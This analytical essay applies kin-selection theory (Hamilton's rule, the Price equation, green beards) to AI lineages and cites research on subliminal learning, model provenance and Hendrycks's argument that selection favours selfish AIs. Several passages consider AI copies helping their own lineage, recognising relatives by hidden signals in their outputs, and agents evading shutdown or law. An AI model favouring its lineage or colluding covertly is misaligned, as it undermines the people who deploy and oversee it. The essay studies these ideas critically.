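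The sex ratios of such insects provide a more exact test. When *N* unrelated females lay their eggs in the same patch, and their sons compete for mates there while their daughters fly away to compete elsewhere, theory predicts the proportion of sons to be (*N* − 1) / 2*N*. This is a quarter with two mothers and approaches a half with many. With one mother the formula gives zero, which biologists interpret as just enough sons to mate with her daughters, since any more would only compete with their brothers. West and colleagues cite support for the theory from insects, mites, spiders, parasitic protozoa and plants. The ratio is less biased towards females in species where some males also disperse, as the argument about competition predicts.

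Biologists call this the cancellation effect. It is a particular problem for the idea that animals help neighbours because neighbours are usually kin. Staying near one's birthplace makes neighbours more closely related, but it also makes them competitors for the same food and space. *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* (2022) notes that in the simplest model these two effects balance exactly, so the rate of dispersal does not affect whether altruism evolves. Many later studies have looked for conditions that upset this balance. According to *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, altruism requires cooperation and competition to differ in how local they are.

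For AI copies, the mismatch would occur if they helped one another but took resources from other models. For example, instances working for different customers might share solutions to common programming errors, and the improvement might win customers from a rival company. By contrast, instances that only shuffle work among themselves on a fixed set of servers gain nothing for their lineage. In an intermediate case, better performance persuades the company to buy more servers, so *d* is smaller than *b* − *c* and the lineage keeps some of the benefit. Someone estimating the pressure towards mutual help therefore needs to know who loses resources because of it at least as much as how similar the copies are.

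### Clonal aphids

Many animals live among genetic copies of themselves. Aphids, for example, reproduce without sex for part of their life cycle, so a single female can found a colony of clones. In some species, certain young aphids are soldiers that attack predators and have fewer offspring than their sisters, or none. If a relatedness of 1 were enough to produce this kind of sacrifice, soldiers should be common.

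Pike, Whitfield and Foster (2007), in *Ecological correlates of sociality in Pemphigus aphids*, estimate that only about 1 per cent of aphid species have soldiers. High relatedness probably helps soldiers evolve, because they seem to have evolved independently at least 17 times in aphids, whereas social life evolved once in ants and fewer than 11 times in wasps and bees. But something else must determine which clonal species evolve soldiers.

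Pike and colleagues looked for it by comparing three aphid species that live in galls, hollow swellings they cause on poplar trees. *Pemphigus populi* has no soldiers. Its gall holds around 43 aphids and stays completely sealed for about two months, keeping predators out. When the galls open, the aphids leave almost at once. The day after they left, 87 per cent of the galls contained predators, intruding aphids or fungi that would have killed any that stayed. *Pemphigus spyrothecae* has aggressive soldiers with bodies specialised for fighting. It occupies its gall for five to six months, reaches a peak of more than 200 aphids, and is still there when the gall develops openings through which predators can enter. *Pemphigus bursarius* is intermediate in most of these respects, and its young defend the gall without specialised bodies.

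All three aphid species are clonal, but they differ in how much a soldier could help its relatives, which is the *b* in Hamilton's rule. A single soldier may save many sisters in an open gall but has nobody to fight in a sealed one. An AI model whose developer keeps several secure backups resembles the aphids in the sealed gall, because guards would add little protection and selection is therefore unlikely to favour them, even with perfect relatedness.

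Three related species are too few to establish the cause. Of the nine *Pemphigus* species that researchers had searched for soldiers, eight had them, and the family tree suggests that basic defence evolved only once in the genus. Counting soldiers may also miss other kinds of altruism. Pike and colleagues, for example, exclude winged aphids, which have fewer offspring but carry the clone to new plants, and so may be making a sacrifice. In *Altruistic defence behaviours in aphids*, Wu, Boivin and colleagues (2010) look for altruistic defence in species without soldier castes. The rarity of soldiers therefore shows that identical genes do not reliably produce extreme sacrifice, but it does not show that the 99 per cent of species without soldiers are selfish.

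Clonal reproduction also does not guarantee that neighbours are clones. *Positive geographic correlation between soldiers' weapon size and defensive prowess* (2022) notes that colonies of *Ceratovacuna japonica*, a species with soldiers, can contain several clones. In another species, *Astegopteryx bambusae*, Uematsu, Yang and Foster (2025) found that average relatedness within colonies on bamboo leaves ranged from 0.06 to 1. Their study, *The kin-selected context of dueling in horned aphids*, is about a behaviour that seems odd among clones, in which an aphid without a feeding site butts the head of one that has found sap and tries to take its place.

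The researchers observed 111 of these contests and genotyped 75 of the pairs. In 42 pairs, or 56 per cent, the opponents were genetically identical. Clones fought for about as long as non-clones, and relatedness did not predict who won, but age did. When the opponents differed in age, the older and larger aphid won 50 of 60 contests. The duels lasted only about three minutes and caused no injuries.

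Uematsu and colleagues suggest that the duels let aphids find out, with little loss to either, which of them has the higher reproductive value, meaning the greater expected contribution to future generations. An older aphid is closer to reproducing, so a young one that gives up its place to an older relative may gain more through that relative than it loses itself. Larger aphids may also win simply because they are stronger, and earlier researchers explained the fights as each aphid pursuing its own advantage. But if the kin-selection account is right, clones can compete and still help their shared genes spread, because the contest gives a scarce resource to the clone that can make the most use of it. By analogy, two AI instances that bid against each other for computing time need not be selfish in the evolutionary sense.

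### An experiment with simulated robots

The test of Hamilton's rule closest to the AI case used robots whose heritable traits were the weights of a neural network. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, simulated groups of eight small wheeled robots in an arena half a metre across. The robots in each group could earn points by pushing eight food items to a white wall. Each robot's network had 33 connection weights, each encoded by one gene. Two of the network's outputs controlled the wheels, and a third determined whether the robot kept the points for an item or gave them all to the other seven robots in equal shares.

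The experimenters directly controlled every term in the rule. They set five ratios of cost to benefit (*c*/*b*), the lowest of which was 0.01, by changing the points for kept and shared items. They set relatedness (*r*) by cloning. A group of eight clones had *r* = 1, a group of seven clones and one unrelated robot had about 0.75, other mixtures had roughly 0.5 and 0.25, and groups of unrelated robots had 0. Each of the 25 combinations ran in 20 separate populations of 1,600 robots for 500 generations. A robot's chance of passing its genome to the next generation was proportional to its points, and random mutations added variation.

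In the first generation, the weights were random and robots shared about half of the food they collected. Over time, sharing became common where *r* was greater than *c*/*b* and rare where it was smaller, as Hamilton's rule predicts. At the lowest *c*/*b*, where sharing gave the others a hundred times what it took from the finder, it spread at every positive level of relatedness but fell almost to zero among unrelated robots.

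The treatments where *r* equalled *c*/*b* are especially relevant to identical copies because they included groups of genetically identical robots for which the cost of sharing equalled its benefit. In these treatments, the average level of sharing did not differ significantly from its starting level of one half. Individual populations drifted up or down by chance, and the standardised variation between them was more than ten times that in the other treatments. Even among clones, selection did not favour sharing when it brought no net gain.

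Hamilton's rule held even though the evolved robots' neural networks broke several assumptions behind its original derivation. Hamilton assumed weak selection, but more than 40 per cent of the mutations tested changed foraging performance by over a quarter. In about 59 per cent of cases, the effect of one mutation also depended on another gene. That the rule still held is encouraging for applying it to much larger neural networks, where the effects of individual weights also depend on one another. The robots also needed no concept of kinship. They could not remember past encounters or tell clones from others.

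But the experimenters designed the selection themselves, making reproduction depend on points and setting the cost and benefit of each act of sharing. They also let robots help members of their own group while competing against the whole population, which largely avoids the cancellation effect. If each group had been limited to a fixed number of descendants, sharing among clones would have brought no advantage. The study shows that Hamilton's rule can predict how network weights evolve under these conditions. Whether the market for language models meets the same conditions would have to be tested separately.

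### When benefits do not add up

The payoffs in the robot experiment were also simple in that a shared item was worth the same to the recipients whether or not they shared food themselves. Between AI agents, the value of one agent's cooperation often depends on whether the other cooperates too. Suppose two instances can complete a task only if each checks the other's work. Checking reduces an instance's reproduction by 2 units. If both check, each gains 3 units. If only one checks, it loses 2 units and neither gains anything.

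Van Veelen gives a version of Hamilton's rule for interactions of this kind:

*r*₀₁*b*₀₁ + *r*₁₁*b*₁₁ > *c*

Here *b*₀₁ is the ordinary benefit of having a helpful partner, *r*₀₁ is ordinary relatedness, and *b*₁₁ is the extra benefit when both partners have the trait. *r*₁₁ is the chance that the partner of an individual with the trait also has it, which equals *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*. In the checking example, *b*₀₁ is 0, *b*₁₁ is 3 and *c* is 2, so the trait spreads when *r*₁₁ is above two thirds. If partners meet at random, more than two thirds of the population must already check for the trait to spread. With *r* = 0.5, more than one third must already check. With *r* = 1, checking spreads from any starting frequency, because an instance that checks always has a partner that also checks.

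Hamilton's rule is therefore unusually easy to apply to pairs of exact copies, at least for a trait that the weights determine. (Copies may also make the same choice because they reason alike, but that is a question about decisions, not selection.) The difficulty returns when copies work with other models. Even if two populations have the same relatedness and the same task, checking can then spread in one and disappear in the other because it started out more common in the first.

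Such cases are at the centre of a long dispute. In *The evolution of eusociality* (2010), Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson attacked inclusive fitness theory and wrote that "Hamilton's rule almost never holds". Patrick Abbot and more than 100 other biologists replied in 2011 that inclusive fitness is just as general as the genetic theory of natural selection.

Experts disagree about Hamilton's rule largely because they define *b* and *c* differently. One approach defines the cost as the difference to the actor between performing an act and not performing it. With costs and benefits of this kind, the simple rule can be wrong when effects do not simply add together. Defenders of the rule's generality instead use a regression, which finds the values of *b* and *c* that best fit a straight-line relationship in data on everyone's traits and offspring. With those values, the rule always gives the right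 direction of change.

The checking example shows a drawback of the regression method, which is that *b* and *c* change with how many instances check. If *r* is 0.5 and 10 per cent of instances check, the regression gives *b* = 1.1 and *c* = 0.9. The product *rb* is 0.55, which is less than *c*, so checking declines. If 90 per cent check, the regression gives *b* = 1.9 and *c* = 0.1, so *rb* is 0.95 and checking spreads. Both predictions are correct, but the "cost" is almost nine tenths lower in the second case, even though the task and the effort of checking are the same. The regression cost also differs from what an experimenter would measure. If an experimenter made randomly chosen instances start checking when only 10 per cent of partners check, those instances would lose an average of 1.7, not 0.9. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, made this comparison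 in a simple model of their own and also found that the two measures of cost differ.

Birch compares the regression version with the statement that a candidate wins a US presidential election if and only if they get more than 269 electoral votes. The statement is true, and breaking the result down by state can be informative, but nobody could use the statement to forecast the winner. Similarly, anyone with enough data to calculate the regression values of *r*, *b* and *c* exactly could calculate the evolutionary change directly. The values may also mislead about causes. Birch discusses a hypothetical "hanger-on" trait, from a critique by Benjamin Allen and colleagues, which makes its bearers seek out individuals that are already successful. The regression gives a positive *b*, as though the trait helped its bearers' partners, even though it has no effect on anyone's fitness. A model that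 operators tended to assign to well-funded teams might appear helpful for the same reason.

Birch still finds the rule useful for sorting explanations. If a trait reduces its bearer's lifetime reproduction but spreads anyway, the cause must be either a benefit to related individuals or something other than selection. Applied to AI, this would at least stop someone from attributing a behaviour to kin selection before showing that it reduces the number of copies the actor leaves. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* (2019) also defends the theory, while accepting that inclusive fitness is undefined to the extent that effects are not additive.

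The accuracy of the approximation depends partly on the strength of selection. Birch argues that the assumptions behind inclusive fitness are close to true when selection is weak and adaptations build up through many small changes. Commercial AI doesn't fit these conditions well. A company may replace a model across its entire service in a day, and the new model may differ from the old one in thousands of ways. Waibel and colleagues' robot experiment shows that the simple rule can hold despite large mutations, but its payoffs were additive, so it doesn't show that the rule would hold for joint tasks like mutual checking.

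Van Veelen proposes choosing the version of Hamilton's rule whose costs and benefits stay constant as the population changes, rather than asking whether the rule holds. Always being correct is no reason to prefer one version, because even a rule with no social term, fitted by regression, gives the right direction of selection. Under van Veelen's criterion, the classical rule suits simple help, and the version with the extra term suits mutual checking. Choosing between them requires evidence about how an individual's reproduction depends on its own behaviour and its partner's.

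This dispute affects predictions less than its tone suggests. Frank, who worked on kin selection for decades, thinks the competing approaches usually reach roughly the same conclusions on the same problem. Hamilton never used the rule to calculate the exact trait that selection would favour. He solved quantitative problems with genetic or game-theory models, then interpreted the results in terms of relatedness, cost and benefit. The same order would suit AI lineages, with researchers first modelling which AIs get copied and why, then asking whether help between copies explains the result.

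## Applying the rule to fine-tuned, distilled and retrained models

Most models descended from another model are not exact copies of it. Developers fine-tune, distil and merge models, and eventually replace them with successors that may start from new random weights. Applying Hamilton's rule to any two of these models requires a value of *r*. One could compare their weights, trace their ancestry, or test whether both have the disposition to help. These methods usually agree at least roughly in animals, but they can give opposite answers in AI models. Only the test for a shared disposition measures the *r* that the rule requires.

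### Weights, ancestry and disposition

The proportion of identical weights is a poor guide to behaviour, although it looks like the counterpart of the proportion of identical genes. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Developers use this training to improve a model's reasoning or to bring its answers closer to what people want, yet it left between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights effectively unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, brought a model with eight billion parameters to 91 per cent on a test of school mathematics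 by training only 13 numbers. Neither group tried to remove a disposition to help copies, but if a change this small can improve a skill, one of similar size could probably remove such a disposition.

Suppose that 10 per cent of the models in a population have the disposition. A developer copies one of them and trains the disposition out of the copy. In the formula *r* = (*p*ᵣ − *p*) / (*p*ₐ − *p*), the original model's *p*ₐ is 1, the altered copy's *p*ᵣ is 0 and the population's *p* is 0.1, so *r* = −0.1 / 0.9 = −0.11. Although 95 per cent of its weights are unchanged, the altered copy is a slightly worse target for help than a model picked at random.

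Weights can also differ while behaviour stays the same. If someone reorders the units inside a layer and moves their connections with them, most weights end up in new positions, but the network computes exactly what it did before.

Ancestry is more durable than any one behaviour. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes tests that use two models' weights to determine whether they were trained independently. The tests still linked Llemma to its ancestor, Llama 2, after further training on 750 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). In biology, *Kinship underlies costly cooperation in Mosuo villages* notes that empirical studies usually calculate relatedness from genealogies. Relatives by descent share genes to about the same degree across the whole genome, so a genealogy gives roughly the right value whichever genes influence helping. Ancestry does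 not give the same assurance that related models share a particular disposition, because a developer can change one on purpose.

*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) shows how far close relatives can diverge. The researchers fine-tuned copies of one model, Qwen3-32B, on different sets of invented articles, reports and forum threads. All the sets drew on the same 1,625 scenarios of people using AI, and differed only in the motives they attributed to those people. The researchers then placed a fine-tuned copy in a simulated group with four other agents, all drawing on a shared resource that they could exhaust. When the copy had been trained on documents about users who exploit others, all 15 groups exhausted the resource before the 12-month simulation ended. When the documents were about users who help others, 14 of 15 groups lasted. The copies had the same parent and nearly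 the same training but had opposite effects on their partners, although cooperating with a group is not the same as helping one's lineage.

The regression definition of *r*, which *Quantitative genetic versions of Hamilton's rule with empirical applications* applies to genetic values, copes with such cases. For a disposition that varies in strength, average strengths can replace the frequencies in the formula. Suppose that the population averages 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that a helper is at 0.8. A fine-tuned descendant at 0.5 has *r* = (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5. A descendant at 0.2 has *r* = 0, and one at 0.05 has *r* = −0.25. Another company's model at 0.8 has *r* = 1, although it shares no ancestor with the helper. (The numbers should describe what each model would pass on, not how it happens to behave under today's prompt.)

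### Model family trees

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced descent among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants, in a tree that spanned five generations. Of its eighteen direct descendants, five were fine-tuned versions and the rest were quantised, or compressed by storing each weight less precisely. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own.

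Laufer and colleagues found that models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did. But siblings, meaning models fine-tuned from the same parent, resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random mutation in asexual organisms should produce the opposite pattern, because two rounds of change separate siblings and only one separates parent from offspring. The researchers conclude that changes are frequent and that developers tend to make them in the same direction. The licence differed in 15 per cent of parent–offspring pairs and the task in 23 per cent. A single ordering of licences, broadly from restrictive to permissive, fitted 84 per cent of the licence changes, and a single ordering of tasks fitted 95 per cent of the task changes.

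These figures come from the descriptions that accompany the models, which the researchers treat as the models' DNA. The descriptions list traits such as licence, language and task, but a licence is not in the weights. About 30 per cent of derived models also have documentation labelled as automatically generated, so siblings could look alike partly because their developers used the same tools. The study is good evidence that descent on Hugging Face is extensive and that change is directed, but it cannot supply a value of *r* for a behaviour.

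Deliberate training would complicate that calculation anyway, because descendants inherit whatever a developer trained into their parent. If developers everywhere train the same disposition into their models, siblings become more alike, but so do unrelated models, and the resemblance between siblings no longer makes them better targets for help.

### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist who took up evolutionary theory, published an equation in 1970 that separates selection from every other source of change. Let *z* be the strength of a trait in a lineage and *w* the number of descendants it leaves, and let bars mark averages. Then

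Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

The covariance term measures selection and is positive when lineages with more of the trait leave more descendants. Biologists call the other term transmission. In it, Δ*z* is the average difference in the trait between a lineage's descendants and the lineage itself. E is an average across lineages, and multiplying by *w* gives more weight to lineages that leave many descendants.

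Suppose three lineages have trait values (*z*) of 0, 0.5 and 1, so the mean, *z̄*, is 0.5. They leave 1, 1 and 2 descendants (*w*), so *w̄* is 4/3. The average of *w* × *z* is (0 + 0.5 + 2) / 3 = 5/6. Subtracting *w̄* × *z̄* = 2/3 gives a covariance of 1/6, and dividing that by *w̄* gives 0.125. If every descendant is an exact copy, the transmission term is zero and the mean trait value rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

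Now suppose that retraining cuts the trait by 0.25 in every descendant of the last two lineages. The values of *w*Δ*z* are 0, −0.25 and −0.5, which average −0.25, and dividing by 4/3 gives −0.1875. Selection still adds 0.125, so the total change is 0.125 − 0.1875 = −0.0625, and the mean falls to 0.4375. Averaging the four descendants' trait values, 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.75, gives the same mean. A cut of 1/6 instead of 0.25 would have exactly cancelled the effect of selection.

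Hamilton's rule concerns only the selection term. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives the rule from that term, and the result has the same form as van Veelen's equation. With retraining, the full change is therefore

Δ*z̄* = (*rb* − *c*) Var(*z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

where *b* and *c* are relative to average reproduction. In the example, Var(*z*) is 1/6. If the differences in copying come entirely from helping and its costs, *rb* − *c* is 0.75. That easily satisfies Hamilton's rule, and the disposition still declines.

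Like the regression version of Hamilton's rule, the Price equation divides up a past change and does not predict the next one. For AI lineages, it is mainly useful as a check against attributing every trend to selection.

Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, shows how easy that mistake is to make. In genetics, the change due to transmission is usually close to zero because cells copy DNA faithfully and mutations are random with respect to their usefulness. People copy songs less faithfully. Nettle simulated 20 generations of 1,000 singers, each of whom learned from five members of the previous generation. In one version, learners preferred teachers with simple songs, and the songs became simpler. In another, learners preferred complex songs but forgot some of the surprising notes. The songs still became simpler, along almost the same curve, even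 though selection favoured complexity.

If successive AI models became more protective of their lineage, the trend alone would not show that selection favoured this trait, nor would a decline show that selection opposed it. Developers might have trained the change in, perhaps unintentionally. An investigator would need to know both how the trait affects copying, which depends on who chooses the models to copy, and how much retraining changes the trait.

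### Distillation and subliminal learning

A family tree also tracks inheritance only from parent to offspring, but in distillation a model can acquire traits from a model in another family, sometimes through outputs unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues named this transfer through unrelated outputs "subliminal learning" in a 2025 paper later published in *Nature*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard replies containing anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may then say "cat" much more often than before.

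Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that had started from different random weights. They also argued theoretically that a student with the same starting weights as its teacher moves in the teacher's direction when it learns from the teacher's outputs. This suggested that transfer might require a shared starting point. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the idea in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small models whose training histories they could compare. For each pairing, they counted the runs in which the student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. The table gives their results for Pythia and, in the last row, OLMo, both families of openly available research models.

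| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student exceeded every control | Median increase in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
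| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer is above chance in every row, so a shared starting point is not necessary, but it makes a large difference. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also reports substantially weaker transfer across models than within one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of preferences for cats, dogs or tigers from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student. But the advantage of a shared model may depend on the method. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's next-token probabilities instead of its numbers, preferences passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. In 13 of the 30, the teacher from a different model had more effect than one made from the student's own base model.

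Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, because the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues found the effect when training all the weights of a Pythia model, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation. In both studies, the strength of transfer varied greatly with the training settings.

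The copying is also imprecise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured how a teacher's preference for one colour changed a student's preference for others, and found clusters of traits that affect one another. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, students of wolf-loving teachers often named the wolverine. Most of this research concerns simple tastes, which may pass between models more easily than a complicated disposition to protect a lineage. If such a disposition does pass, ancestry will influence where it spreads, because models learn traits more readily from close relatives, but *r* will still depend on which models end up with the disposition.

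Bacteria also acquire genes through plasmids, small pieces of DNA that move between cells. Some biologists proposed that a plasmid carrying a gene for cooperation could make neighbouring cells related at that gene even when the rest of their DNA differed. In *Is cooperation favored by horizontal gene transfer?*, Scott, West and colleagues (2023) found that in theory this works well only while the plasmid is rare. Once it is common, few cells remain for it to enter, and relatedness at that gene falls back towards the level for ordinary genes. *Genes for cooperation are not more likely to be carried by plasmids* reports an empirical result consistent with this.

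If only models with the disposition acted as teachers in distillation, *r* between partners would also fall as the disposition became more common. Suppose that models work in random pairs and that, when only one partner has the disposition, the other acquires it half the time before either gives any help. If 1 per cent of models have it at the start, *r* is about 0.66. If 90 per cent do, *r* is about 0.13. But a model without the disposition can also be the teacher, and its student may then lose it. If half the mixed pairs still end up alike but either partner is equally likely to be the teacher, *r* is 0.5 however common the disposition is. Distillation can therefore keep unrelated models similar even when the disposition is common, which plasmids cannot do, provided that it happens often between the models that interact.

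Merging gives a model two or more parents. Laufer and colleagues found it much rarer than other kinds of descent and left it out of their family comparisons. If a merged model's disposition were the average of its parents', merging random pairs would halve the variance of the trait in each generation and so, by the Price equation, halve the effect of selection. But averaging two models' weights does not necessarily average their behaviour, so the only way to find *r* is to test the merged model.

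A successor trained from new random weights inherits nothing directly from the old model. The old model's disposition may still reappear in it because the company reuses the same data and methods, or because the new training data include the old model's outputs. If the disposition disappears from the successor, but a rival company distils the old model into a product that has it, selection on the old model would favour helping the rival's product over the official successor.

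### Green beards and the Avida experiments

Individuals can direct help to others who share their disposition only if those others show some sign of it. Hamilton suggested that a gene might produce such a sign, and Dawkins later gave the example of a green beard. According to *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects*, the gene, or a tightly linked group of genes, must make its bearers altruistic, give them a visible marker, and make them direct their help to others with the marker. This system is vulnerable to mutants that have the beard but do not help. Biologists expected greenbeard genes to be rare, but they have found several. *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum* describes one in a social amoeba, whose cells behave altruistically only if their partners carry matching versions of two genes.

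*Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting* (Clune, Goldsby and colleagues, 2010) compared green beards with other ways of choosing whom to help. The experiments used Avida, software in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Each experiment consisted of 50 runs, and each run began with 3,600 identical 100-instruction programs on a grid. Each instruction had a 0.75 per cent chance of mutating when copied, and offspring combined instructions from two parents. Programs with more energy ran faster and reproduced more. The researchers added instructions for donating energy to a neighbour. Each donation took 5 units from the donor and gave the recipient 50, and a program could make at most 100 donations in its life. The starting programs contained none of these instructions, so donating could only arise by mutation.

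When programs could donate to a parent or offspring, or to a random neighbour, they evolved to donate to kin almost as often as the limit allowed. The researchers then added an instruction that donated only to neighbours whose code was more than 85 per cent the same as the donor's. Programs evolved to use it about 90 times each, and donated to kin fewer than 10 times. This fits the theory, because close similarity in code was a better sign of a shared donating instruction than kinship was.

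Clune and colleagues also added a green-beard instruction, which donated energy only to neighbours that had the same instruction and had used it at least once. This should have worked even better, because programs that used it could never waste energy on a neighbour without it, but selection still favoured donating by similarity.

The reason is that each donation takes 5 units from the giver and adds 50 to the receiver. Suppose that two neighbours both qualify as green-bearded, and that one makes two donations to the other and receives one in return. The generous program gains 50 − 10 = 40 units, while the stingy one gains 100 − 5 = 95. Two generous programs would gain 90 each and two stingy ones only 45, so generosity is better for the pair, but the stingy program does better in a mixed pair. Since one donation was enough to qualify for help, selection reduced giving towards one. The researchers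 confirmed this by requiring 1, 25, 50 or 100 donations to qualify. In each case, giving rose to about the required number and little further. When 100 donations were required, helping based on the green beard did better than helping based on kinship or similarity.

They then made the marker track the level of altruism. Programs with a new instruction donated only to others that had it and that made the same number of donations as they did, as if each level of giving had its own beard colour. A mutant that gave less lost the help of its former partners. This mechanism also beat kinship and similarity, and average giving rose nearly to the maximum and stayed high. Altruism evolved between programs that differed in about half their code because they shared the same level of giving. On average, it took about 53 changes to turn the donor's code into the recipient's, compared with 14 for donations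 to kin and 7 for donations by similarity.

Giving based on kinship or similarity did not require a separate check on generosity, because programs with similar code tended to give similar amounts. A stingy mutant could exploit its close relatives, but its descendants soon interacted mainly with each other, and more generous groups outcompeted them.

Clune and colleagues built the beard-colour instruction into their experiments, and it identified how each partner gave without error. They doubt that a single gene in nature could change the marker, the generosity and the choice of partner together. *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast* describes a natural green-beard gene that works by degrees, which suggests that such genes need not be all-or-nothing. Clune and colleagues' experiments show what selection favours if an accurate marker exists, but they don't test how likely one is to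 arise.

### Names and writing style as markers

A model's name is a poor marker for AI agents to recognise each other by, though an obvious one. Any operator can put any name in a prompt, so a model can carry the name without the disposition to help others that carry it. Companies also keep a family name through many rounds of retraining, during which the disposition may weaken or vanish. A habit of helping every model with the right name would then have the same weakness as the green beard that required only one donation.

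A name can nevertheless affect which traits a model shows. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student then mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers about its favourite animal under that prompt, but in only 0.9 per cent under a prompt that called it Qwen. Two instances with these same weights but different names would therefore hardly share the trait. But the link between name and trait came from one round of fine-tuning, and another developer could link the same name to different behaviour.

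Writing style is harder to fake because it comes largely from training. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) found that a derived model's outputs are usually closer to its parent's than to an unrelated model's. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on models memorising recent training examples better than early ones. Someone who knows the order of a model's training examples can test whether a text came from one of its descendants. Both are statistical tests that investigators run, often over many outputs, so they do not show that an AI agent could recognise a relative from one message.

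Even a perfect reading of style would identify a model's ancestry, not whether it has the disposition. Like the kinship rule in Avida, it would be useful as long as relatives tended to share the disposition. Fine-tuning can break that connection by making one copy of a model a good partner and another a bad one. Distillation can also break it, by giving an unrelated model its teacher's style. Whether language models favour their own family at all is a question for experiments.

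Subliminal learning suggests a marker that might be closer to a green beard, because the trait itself alters the model's outputs. Tang and colleagues generated artificial number sequences that matched a biased teacher's sequences only in how often each number appeared. In Pythia models, the artificial sequences passed on 40 to 92 per cent as much of the teacher's preference as its real sequences did. If another model could detect such a pattern, it could in principle recognise the trait without knowing the teacher's ancestry. The experiments show that training on the outputs changes a student model, but they don't show that a model can detect the pattern during a conversation.

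The strength of the signal is also unreliable. In the experiments that used the teacher's probabilities, Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on documents that stated it either at the beginning or at the end. Both groups of teachers had about equally strong preferences, but the group whose documents stated the preference at the beginning passed on much less of it. A helper that relied on this signal would misjudge how strongly its partners had the trait, and partners that gave little could again receive as much as those that gave a lot.

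## Checking whether selection acts on AI lineages, and what it rewards

Hamilton's rule predicts whether selection would favour a disposition to help one's lineage, but not whether selection acts on AI systems at all. In 1970 Lewontin reduced evolution by natural selection to three conditions: members of a population differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents (inheritance), and some variants leave more offspring than others (differential reproduction). These conditions don't require genes or living things, so a population of AI models could meet them.

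A population can meet all three conditions without selection having shaped the trait of interest. In an appendix to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) adopts a stricter version from Godfrey-Smith. The trait itself must be part of the reason some individuals leave more copies, and the variation must last into the next generation without a systematic bias in how offspring turn out. For selection to have shaped a disposition to protect one's line, some models must protect their line more readily than others, their successors must keep the difference, and people or machines must copy those models more because of it. This rules out a disposition that spreads only because it occurs alongside good coding, and one that developers regularly train out.

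### Hendrycks's argument for selfish AIs

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Its first premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition between companies and between armed forces leaves people little control over which systems succeed. Its second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. Hendrycks follows Dawkins in defining selfishness by behaviour, so an AI is selfish if it acts in ways that spread its own information at the expense of others, whatever its motives. An AI that makes sacrifices for similar AIs but not for humans is selfish by this definition, so many dispositions that preserve a lineage would also count as selfish.

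Hendrycks thinks AI development easily meets the three conditions. AIs vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. They inherit traits through copying, modification and imitation, and even a model trained from scratch reuses designs and datasets that worked before. They differ in reproductive success because people adopt some and drop others. Being useful helps an AI spread, but so does merely appearing useful or being hard to switch off. A business will probably keep an AI it depends on every day over one that is simple to deactivate.

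Competition then favours less restrained agents. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so a company that gives the looser order will tend to win. Hendrycks also points to the trend in chess computers from Deep Blue, which followed explicit rules that people could inspect, to successors that learned for themselves, performed better and were much harder to understand.

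Hendrycks argues that kin selection would not make AIs kind to humans, because preserving humans would not spread an AI's information. He adds that people are more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that AIs will have far more in common with one another, so kin selection would make them nepotistic. The passage reverses Hamilton's rule by saying that kin selection requires a cost–benefit ratio greater than relatedness. The ratio must be smaller than relatedness (*c*/*b* < *r*, or equivalently *rb* > *c*). This error does not affect the conclusion about humans, because no benefit is large enough when *r* is zero. The prediction of nepotism among AIs is weaker, because it treats overall similarity as relatedness. Two rival companies' models can be much more like each other than either is like a person and still have an *r* of zero or less.

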